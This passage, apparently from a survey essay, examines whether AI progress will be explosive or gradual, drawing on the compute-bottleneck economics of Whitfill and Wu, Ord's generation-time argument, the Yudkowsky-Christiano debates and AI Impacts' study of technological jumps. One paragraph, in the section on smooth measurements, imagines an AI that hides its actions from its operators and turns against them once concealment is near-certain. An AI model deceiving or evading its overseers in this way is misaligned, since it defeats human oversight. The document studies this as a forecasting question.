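The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, they can't. When σ is 0.5 the formula simplifies to

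$$F=\frac{2KL}{K+L}.$$

One unit of each input gives an output of 1. If computing power stays fixed, ten times as much labour raises output to 20/11, or about 1.8. A hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount of labour raises it above 2. The next table compares this with higher elasticities.

| Elasticity, σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
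|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 (formula's limiting case) | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | Unlimited |

The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.8, it is 16 times the starting output. So two people can agree that compute is a bottleneck while one expects research to speed up at most twofold and the other expects it to speed up more than tenfold for a while.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines this formula with the growth model. If σ is above 1, an $r$ above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, $r$ has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

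They then tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, that would suggest computing and researchers are substitutes. Using raw computing power as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, well above the threshold.

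They got the opposite answer by assuming that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. On this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments.

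The disagreement is therefore mainly about what a useful experiment is. The data can't settle it, because there were only 27 yearly observations and the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much computing as training, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant across years and companies. They acknowledge that the lower estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may define research differently, but the gap between them shows that outsiders know little about how much computing goes to research.

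Even the higher estimate is fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing. That moves it across the threshold, though they describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks. In practice, a value of 0.89 would still be a loose constraint, since with equal weights it allows research output to grow about 300-fold.

Forethought suggests that better algorithms could get around the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. This works only if the experiments can stay the same size. Better algorithms also let companies train more capable models, and if experiments have to grow with those models, each one will need as much compute as before.

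Better research taste might ease the shortage of chips in a way that more efficient algorithms don't. If researchers can reliably predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, a company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, that factor doesn't affect whether an explosion is possible as long as it stays fixed. But if each generation of AI learned more from small experiments than the last, the shortage of chips would matter less and less. Research taste therefore affects both how much work AI can take over and how much computing that work requires.

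Progress in algorithms might depend on chips in another way. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that improvements in training methods had helped mostly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case by writing capability as $C=\min(A,T)\cdot T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until $A$ reaches $T$, after which capability stays at $T^2$ until the company gets more chips.

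The historical pattern may have a more hopeful explanation, though. Companies were rapidly buying more chips, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale and little reason to look for ones that need fewer chips. A company with millions of AI researchers and no new chips would have more reason to look for the second kind.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company test the bottleneck by giving randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra computing and comparing their progress. They also propose cheaper versions that use additional AI labour or ask managers how much faster they would go with twice as much of each input.

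### How quickly can the loop turn?

In the growth model, every improvement helps with research immediately, but a better training method makes the AIs doing the research more capable only after a company has trained a model with it. Ord calls the length of one improvement cycle the generation time. It can be seconds when an AI rewrites the software that manages its own work, months when it improves the initial training of its successor, and decades when it designs a replacement for the machines that make the most advanced chips.

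Including this delay changes the mathematics. If a generation can never take less than, say, a week, then only finitely many generations fit into any year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by a fixed date, no matter how large the improvements are. Let $T_n$ be the duration of generation $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that infinite growth by a fixed date needs two things:

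$$\sum_n T_n<\infty\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_n\Delta A_n=\infty.$$

The generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite total, and the improvements must add up without limit. Solomonoff's 1985 model meets both conditions. In it, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling in speed also makes the AI researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and the total approaches four years. With intervals like these, the improvements don't have to grow, and adding the same fixed amount each time would be enough. Even an enormous improvement every year would not be enough, because the intervals would never get shorter.

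Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while, but not to head for infinity. In the sequence he finds most plausible, AI capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then speeds up as AI shortens each generation, becomes exponential again at a much faster pace once the generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. It could level off well before any ultimate limit on intelligence, for example at the limit of silicon chips or of neural networks.

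Ord's theorem makes infinite growth less plausible, but it does not rule out any of the speeds that people would find alarming. If each generation took a month and doubled capability, there would be no mathematical singularity, but AI would be about 4,000 times as capable after a year. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

An explosion would be hard to recognise from measurements. Monthly growth could rise from 10% to 20% to 30% and continue in the same pattern forever without reaching a singularity, even though it might look like the approach to one. Without strong assumptions about how the curve continues, no finite stretch of data can confirm or exclude infinite growth. Some measures could even reach infinity harmlessly. An infinite METR time horizon would mean that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test,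 but the model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how close they were to the minimum.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop using the data available in 2026. They multiplied three quantities: the return to research, the increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from more efficient software. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even if staff and computing power stop growing.

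They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, which requires each point to increase research effort by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

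The actual gain seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a doubling every eight points, or about 9% per point. The shortfall is less than a factor of two, much smaller than Naam estimated.

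The 9% figure is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the overall gain in research, because research also depends on computing power. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

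The result also depends heavily on the return to research, an uncertain input that can reverse the conclusion by itself. With a gain of 9% per point, an $r$ of about 1.8 would cross the threshold, which is within the range Epoch estimated for computer vision. The economists cite a 2026 estimate that software efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the loop would already sustain itself. Effort has probably been growing faster than that, which would make $r$ lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

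Two of the paper's economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, make the same point in a July 2026 note for METR, where both work. They call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation leaves out the money that better AI brings in. Companies can spend it on chips and data, which would strengthen the loop by easing the shortages that hold back research. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, these purchases can make progress accelerate even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. But the purchases depend on sales, construction and chip manufacturing, so this acceleration would be slower, and people outside the AI companies would see it.

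## The argument that progress will stay gradual

Many gradualists accept that AI will speed up AI research, and some expect the eventual result to be as dramatic as anything Good described. Unlike those who predict a hard takeoff, they expect weaker systems to speed research up first, by a little and then somewhat more. They think competitors will notice these systems, copy the useful parts and make money from them well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

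### Many small insights

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from their 2008 argument. Hanson opened it with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. UberTool uses each generation of tools to build the next and keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that tools do sometimes improve one another quickly, but that these bursts usually run out, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

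The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart had understood earlier than almost anyone which tools would matter, and his team used its own tools to make better ones. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that effective tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

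Hanson also wrote that a winner tends to pull further ahead of its competitors when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leads tend to be smaller when quality depends on many minor choices, when firms need inputs from each other, or when information leaks. He thought leaks were the main reason that the winners in farming and industry were less dominant than the winner at the origin of life, where one form seems to have eliminated every other.

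Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's software made his engineers' work easier but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that improves its own design also improves the designer. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

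Language models have given both Hanson and Yudkowsky some evidence. Sam Altman has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which fits Hanson's account. But both models use the transformer, a fairly simple design, and Yudkowsky thinks GPT-3's wide range of abilities refutes Hanson's belief that each domain needs its own machinery. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, also counts it against Hanson that he was more optimistic about Cyc, a project to build intelligence from a huge database of logically connected facts. None of this shows that one project can get far ahead of the rest, though. Google published the transformer and its competitors adopted it, which is the kind of leak Hanson had in mind.

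### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's case relies more on competition than on the size of insights. He argued in 2018 that it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of a technology than the technology itself. If many people want the technology and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build the worse version first.

The profit motive strengthens the argument. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed, Christiano considered a company that could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. He reasoned that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. That developer would have had six months of enormous profits.

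He applied similar reasoning to the point when people stop contributing to research. He expects that by then they will be improving its output only modestly, so their departure won't suddenly remove a severe bottleneck. If AI does its part instantly and people's share of the work shrinks steadily from a fifth to a tenth and then a hundredth, research accelerates from five times its old speed to ten times and then a hundred times, without a jump. But if the last fifth is a single skill that AI acquires all at once, research jumps from five times its old speed to whatever pace chips and experiments allow.

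*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers it unlikely that research ability is a single indivisible skill. It points out that in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so it must be possible to be good enough for two-thirds of research but not all of it. This is a persuasive argument that AI could automate only part of research for a time, but it doesn't show how long that stage will last.

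Christiano also made an exception to his argument. He told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff would be very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, people couldn't or wouldn't use it to speed up AI research, and then one day that changed. Unused abilities would have built up in the meantime.

### A search for jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, tested how often technologies improve abruptly. The researchers gathered likely examples of abrupt progress from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one, they chose a measure, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical data. They then extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and measured how far ahead of it each new record was.

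They expressed the result in years. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at the old rate, made in five years, so it is a jump of 95 years. The researchers called jumps of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend, which they couldn't determine when the data were sparse or erratic.

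A study of 38 trends in about 21 areas found 88 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and those 14 came from ten events.

| Event | What improved | Approximate jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | 400 |
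| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made means | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
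| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. The share among all technologies may be lower, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps. If only 5% of all trends contained one, but those trends were ten times as likely as the others to attract a researcher's attention, about a third of the sample would still contain a jump. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound, although it followed some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps in them.

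In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but "still not that common". On average, they supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. The two AI trends in the study contained no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known 2012 image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of its trend. As Grace says, two examples are few. The image contest also had only two earlier years for comparison.

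Some details support Christiano's view. Jumps were most frequent in product features, such as a ship's size, that are desirable but aren't the main purpose of the product. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper, although the evidence on that is weak. If jumps mostly happen in things people aren't trying hard to maximise, an industry that competes to make AI useful should see fewer jumps.

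Other details support Yudkowsky's view. Aircraft improved for 16 years after the Wright brothers' first flight without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one could, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Gradual improvement had led to a sudden jump in the record once range passed a threshold. Grace also noticed that jumps often marked the start of faster progress. Fifteen trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She cautions that this was a quick observation and needs checking.

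### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky thinks the evolution of human intelligence is a more relevant precedent than the history of inventions. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humanity's "brain tech" but less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point by comparing brain sizes. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships.

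Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for these abilities. A chimpanzee gains little from a talent for science or for building up knowledge over generations, so evolution could leave easy improvements in these areas untouched for millions of years. The Astral Codex Ten post compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department, then sees sales soar when it finally opens one. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they have a strong incentive to find any simple change that would make a model ten times as useful early on.

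Yudkowsky replies that this doesn't explain why the step from chimpanzees was so small. Evolution selected early humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and people with much the same brains later built nuclear reactors. He infers that a small change in design can bring a very wide range of abilities at once. Companies looking for general intelligence might find such a change sooner than evolution did, but its effects would not necessarily be smaller.

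Christiano thinks the first general systems will be weak. If generality is very valuable, he argues, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it as early as possible, while everything else about those systems is still crude. Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true", but objected that a company could then give the same system a hundred times as much computing power, which evolution couldn't do to a brain. Christiano's argument makes weak general systems likely, but it doesn't guarantee that several years will pass before strong ones.

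*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the jump in human abilities to culture. Most of what an animal learns dies with it. Once humans could pass knowledge on, culture could advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived. Developers don't erase everything a model has learned every time they slightly change its design, so the post calls human evolution a very bad basis for predictions about AI. This considerably weakens the analogy between AI and human evolution. Language models already train on much of humanity's written knowledge, so they have had at least part of the benefit that humans got from culture.

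The analogy with human evolution doesn't clearly imply a takeoff of hours. About seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of the history of AI research since 1955 is about one year. The Astral Codex Ten post that makes this calculation calls the comparison forced. A one-year takeoff would still count as fast on Christiano's economic test, because a chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output.

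### The nuclear pile

Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that "before" might mean five days rather than five years. He compared this to a nuclear pile, an early type of reactor in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes an average of $k$ further splits, the reaction is $k^n$ times its original size after $n$ generations. Over 10,000 generations, a $k$ of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000, while a $k$ of 0.999 reduces it almost to nothing. An hour before the first pile, in Chicago, sustained a reaction, its $k$ was only slightly below 1.

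This is a sound objection to the rule that gradual changes in design produce gradual changes in results. How well it applies to AI depends on how long a generation lasts. After 100 generations, the first reaction has grown by about 11% and the second has shrunk by about 10%, but generations in a pile last a fraction of a second, so thousands soon pass. If each generation of AI takes months, a system just over the threshold will move ahead slowly. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires very short generations or very large gains in each.

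Physicists can also predict when a pile's reaction will sustain itself by watching its neutron count rise. If an outside source supplies neutrons steadily, a pile below the threshold multiplies their number by $1/(1-k)$, which is 10 when $k$ is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. AI researchers have no equally reliable equation. The Astral Codex Ten post questions whether AI has a comparable threshold, since any system that can consistently improve itself is "critical" in some sense. But because new ideas get harder to find, there could be a threshold at a return to research of 1.

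### Smooth measurements and abrupt effects

Progress can be smooth on a graph and still surprise people, because the trend might predict when models will reach a certain score without showing what they will be able to do at that score. After the 2021 debate, the commenter Matthew Barnett pointed out that the early GPT models mostly continued the existing trend on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well language models predict text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have told from those scores when a model would become useful.

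Christiano found this objection "totally bogus". He was willing to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any benchmark then in use, and invited Yudkowsky to suggest better measures if those were the wrong ones. The challenge was fair, because without an agreed measure almost any outcome can look smooth or sudden in hindsight.

But some of Yudkowsky's examples don't depend on the choice of graph. Suppose an AI wants to act against its operators and steadily gets better at hiding what it does. At 95% concealment it would probably do nothing, because it would expect them to catch it. Near 100% it might act. A smooth improvement in its ability to hide would then lead to an abrupt change in its behaviour. Competition between companies wouldn't prevent that change, and it wouldn't show up in their revenue beforehand.

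### What each side expected to see

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in an online chat and tried to find predictions on which their views differed. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field until its output matched that of people. He thought its impact would then take something like a year to double, rather than weeks. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with a very significant speed-up in coding before any takeoff was complete.

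Christiano also expected spending to grow enormously. He estimated that about $10 billion a year was then going to AI research and about $100 billion to hardware research, and he imagined totals more like trillions, with chip manufacturing expanding rapidly. Yudkowsky regarded AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a break in the trend. Christiano's explanation was that progress comes more easily where people have spent little, and that work on Go programs had moved from lone programmers to a large corporate team. He therefore expected fewer surprises of that kind from an industry that had already invested trillions.

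Yudkowsky was more reluctant to forecast the intermediate stages. His confident claims were about AI well beyond the human level, and he expected the period before it to be turbulent. He expected coding systems to improve in jumps, and the decisive system to be a research prototype far more advanced than anything on sale. One of the clearest differences in the conversation emerged when Christiano described an AI industry with trillions in spending and perhaps trillions in revenue, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

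On most other questions their forecasts for the next few years were similar. Christiano expected steady growth that would eventually accelerate, and Yudkowsky expected fairly steady growth until a sudden catastrophe. An observation can favour one theory over another only if the two theories give it different probabilities. If Christiano's view implied a 90% chance of steadily improving coding assistants and Yudkowsky's implied 80%, their arrival would shift the odds towards Christiano by a factor of only 1.125. The amount of code that AI now writes fits Christiano's prediction, but it doesn't refute the view that a sudden break will come later. The two men needed another three months to find something to bet on, which was the International Mathematical Olympiad.

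### Gradual progress can still be fast

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's answer about evolution, notes that even his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. In the 2021 chat, he described a point at which AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. He suggested that the next doubling might take another six months, and the one after that three. If each doubling continued to take half as long as the last, the field would reach 32 times its pre-AI speed a little over eleven months after the first doubling, without any sudden jump.

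Christiano based this expectation partly on economic history. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, using estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong. The doubling that ended in AD 1000 took 1,000 years. Later ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. He sees AI as another, faster step in the same acceleration. But in the same list, the next doubling took 20 years and the one after that was taking longer still, which is a problem for his argument because AI would first have to restart the acceleration.

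Kokotajlo looked for past growth that would have broken Christiano's rule that a slower doubling comes before a much faster one. One near-exception was the period after 1300, when output doubled in 300 years after failing to double in the previous 1,200. But output had doubled over an earlier 1,200-year period that ended by 1200, and a decline then reversed part of that gain.

Ship sizes show why extending such curves is risky. By some measures, the Royal Navy's largest warships grew along a curve that steepened towards infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only about 11 to 13 years early instead of 400, so whether it was a jump depends on how one draws the trend. But by many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, and Grace wonders whether shipbuilders had run into a new constraint.

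## What could stop or slow AI progress

Some limits to a technology are laws of nature, and others are temporary. Shipbuilders didn't exceed the size of the *Great Eastern* for forty years, but they later built much larger ships. People who think AI is nearing a limit may likewise mean different things. Some mean that physics caps the amount of computing, or that companies will run short of data, chips, power or money. Others mean that present training methods can't produce certain abilities, that greater intelligence wouldn't achieve much, or that society will be slow to adopt AI. Evidence for one of these claims often has no bearing on the others. For example, new power stations would end a shortage of electricity, but they wouldn't fix a training method that couldn't teach a model to plan.

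### Physical limits on computation

Even people who expect an intelligence explosion accept that physics sets some limit. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly his Singularity Institute), Yudkowsky writes that the smartest possible mind still couldn't expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy. A conventional computer with a fixed power supply also has a maximum speed, because erasing one bit of information takes at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of energy, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules.

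The philosopher David Thorstad thinks physical obstacles will matter much sooner than that. His example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is computer chips. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. But the smallest transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat as manufacturers pack in more transistors. He expects every route to better AI to meet similar obstacles, and growth to slow at least while people look for ways around them.

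Physics will soon stop AI progress only if no possible design can do much better than today's with the same energy. That is hard to believe, because the human brain runs on about 20 watts. The largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), which is enough to power about 47 million brains. Human-level intelligence is therefore physically possible with far less energy than AI companies now use, although nobody knows how to build it. Even if transistors stop shrinking, companies can still buy more chips for as long as they can afford them.

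### Chips, power and money

Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The supply of computing power can't grow that fast forever. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% on the previous year, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029. Investors are unlikely to pay for that unless revenue from AI grows enormously too.

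Electricity could run short even sooner. Suppose that each year the largest data centre had to provide five times as much computing, while chips became 50% more efficient. Its power demand would rise about 3.3-fold a year, from 946 megawatts to about 10.5 gigawatts after two years, which is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

Chip production depends on mines, specialised machinery and factories that cost billions of dollars. Thorstad doesn't find it plausible that companies could make all these processes thousands of times more efficient overnight, and a delay in any of them could hold up the rest. Supply is still expanding. Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) that Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, more than doubled its revenue to $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026. Higher prices may explain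 part of the increase.

If one of these shortages were holding AI back, the computing used for training would grow more slowly, and so would the models' abilities. Rising prices alone wouldn't prove that a shortage was holding AI back, because booming demand also raises prices. The best argument against chips and power as limits is that better software gets more out of the equipment companies already own. A software-driven takeoff wouldn't need new factories, but a shortage of computing for experiments could still prevent it.

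Thorstad also doubts that more computing power would increase intelligence much. He cites a 2022 study in which Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

Whether AI progress is exponential depends partly on how researchers measure performance. Chess and Go ratings use a scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in points means exponentially better odds. Thorstad wrote that no one had offered a plausible measure showing consistent exponential improvement. The following year METR published its time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. People can dispute whether it measures intelligence, but it is the kind of evidence Thorstad said was missing.

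Thorstad also makes a mathematical mistake when he reasons that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, exponential growth in intelligence requires faster than exponential growth in computing. Let computing power be $C=e^{gt}$, where $g$ is its growth rate and $t$ is time. If intelligence follows the logarithm of $C$, it equals $gt$ and grows only linearly, as he expects. But if it follows the square root of $C$, it equals $e^{gt/2}$, which still grows exponentially, at half the rate. The time horizon fits the second pattern better, since it grew exponentially but more slowly than training compute.

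### Data that a computer can't check

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, if trends continued, developers would use up the stock of public human-written text, about 300 trillion word fragments, between 2026 and 2032. For mathematics and code, companies have largely avoided this limit by generating their own practice material and checking it automatically. By 2026 the debate had therefore shifted to tasks that are hard to check, such as managing a company or planning a long research project.

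Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, told Transformer that a shortage of such data will slow an intelligence explosion, because AI research consists of many skills that people learn from experience. Researchers must coordinate dozens of projects and run computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of what they know exists only in their heads, and some of what they need to know depends on studies nobody has run.

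Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that they would then have to work out how to train on this new kind of data. Delays like these could lengthen a takeoff by several years. AI-generated data wouldn't obviously help, because a model that doesn't understand a messy workplace can't imitate one realistically.

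Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, sees a similar shortage of people. Training models to resist malicious instructions requires experts in attacking AI systems, and good ones are in limited supply. He warned Transformer that developers who hurry will "just produce slop". McIntyre knows this market well, but he also has a commercial interest in saying that good environments are hard to make, because his company sells them.

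Tom Davidson of Forethought expects companies to overcome the data shortage quickly. They already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and some people guess that they use about 20% of their computing power to generate more. He also thinks AI will become able to learn from much less data. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which shows that far more efficient learning is possible. An AI system that could quickly pick up law, video games and drug discovery would probably have found a general way of learning, and might then need only a small sample of human work to learn each new field.

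Reed answers that efficient learning can't make up for data that doesn't exist. This is convincing for skills whose results take decades to appear, such as running a company successfully over the long term, but less so for AI research, where a system can run experiments and learn from the results, though each experiment takes time and computing power. Developers could test the disagreement by training a model only on easily checked tasks and measuring how much it improved in fields where it had no practice. If every new field still needed its own supply of experts, Reed would be right about the delay.

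### What present methods can learn

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models can't reach human-level intelligence but that other kinds of AI could. According to Sarma and colleagues, he thinks a system that produces text one fragment at a time lacks sensory experience, the ability to plan, and a world model, meaning an internal representation that lets it predict the effects of its actions. He proposes a different design that would learn abstract representations by observing the world. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reported that he still held this view of language models.

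Comparing a language model with a system of LeCun's design on unfamiliar planning tasks, using the same computing power, would provide good evidence. But "language model" no longer describes a fixed method, because today's systems also learn by trial and error and use other software. If one of them learned to plan well, LeCun could reasonably attribute its success to those additions.

This has already happened with a test from François Chollet, another critic of scaling (making models, data and training runs bigger). His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that require inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was vastly larger than earlier models but scored only about 10%, while people scored above 95%. Chollet concluded that making the initial training run bigger doesn't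 produce flexible intelligence. He thought methods that let a model adapt while working on a problem were more promising.

Such methods soon solved the puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the model in interactive environments without telling it the rules. The best score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, but by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under standard conditions, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet was probably right that larger training runs weren't enough by themselves, but progress continued because companies changed their methods.

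Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a broader criticism in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that data for initial training is finite and that he didn't believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thinks the basic problem is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations.

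Sutskever compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well will probably have the better career. Sutskever suspects that developers make the problem worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. This would help explain why a model that excels on a hard test can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

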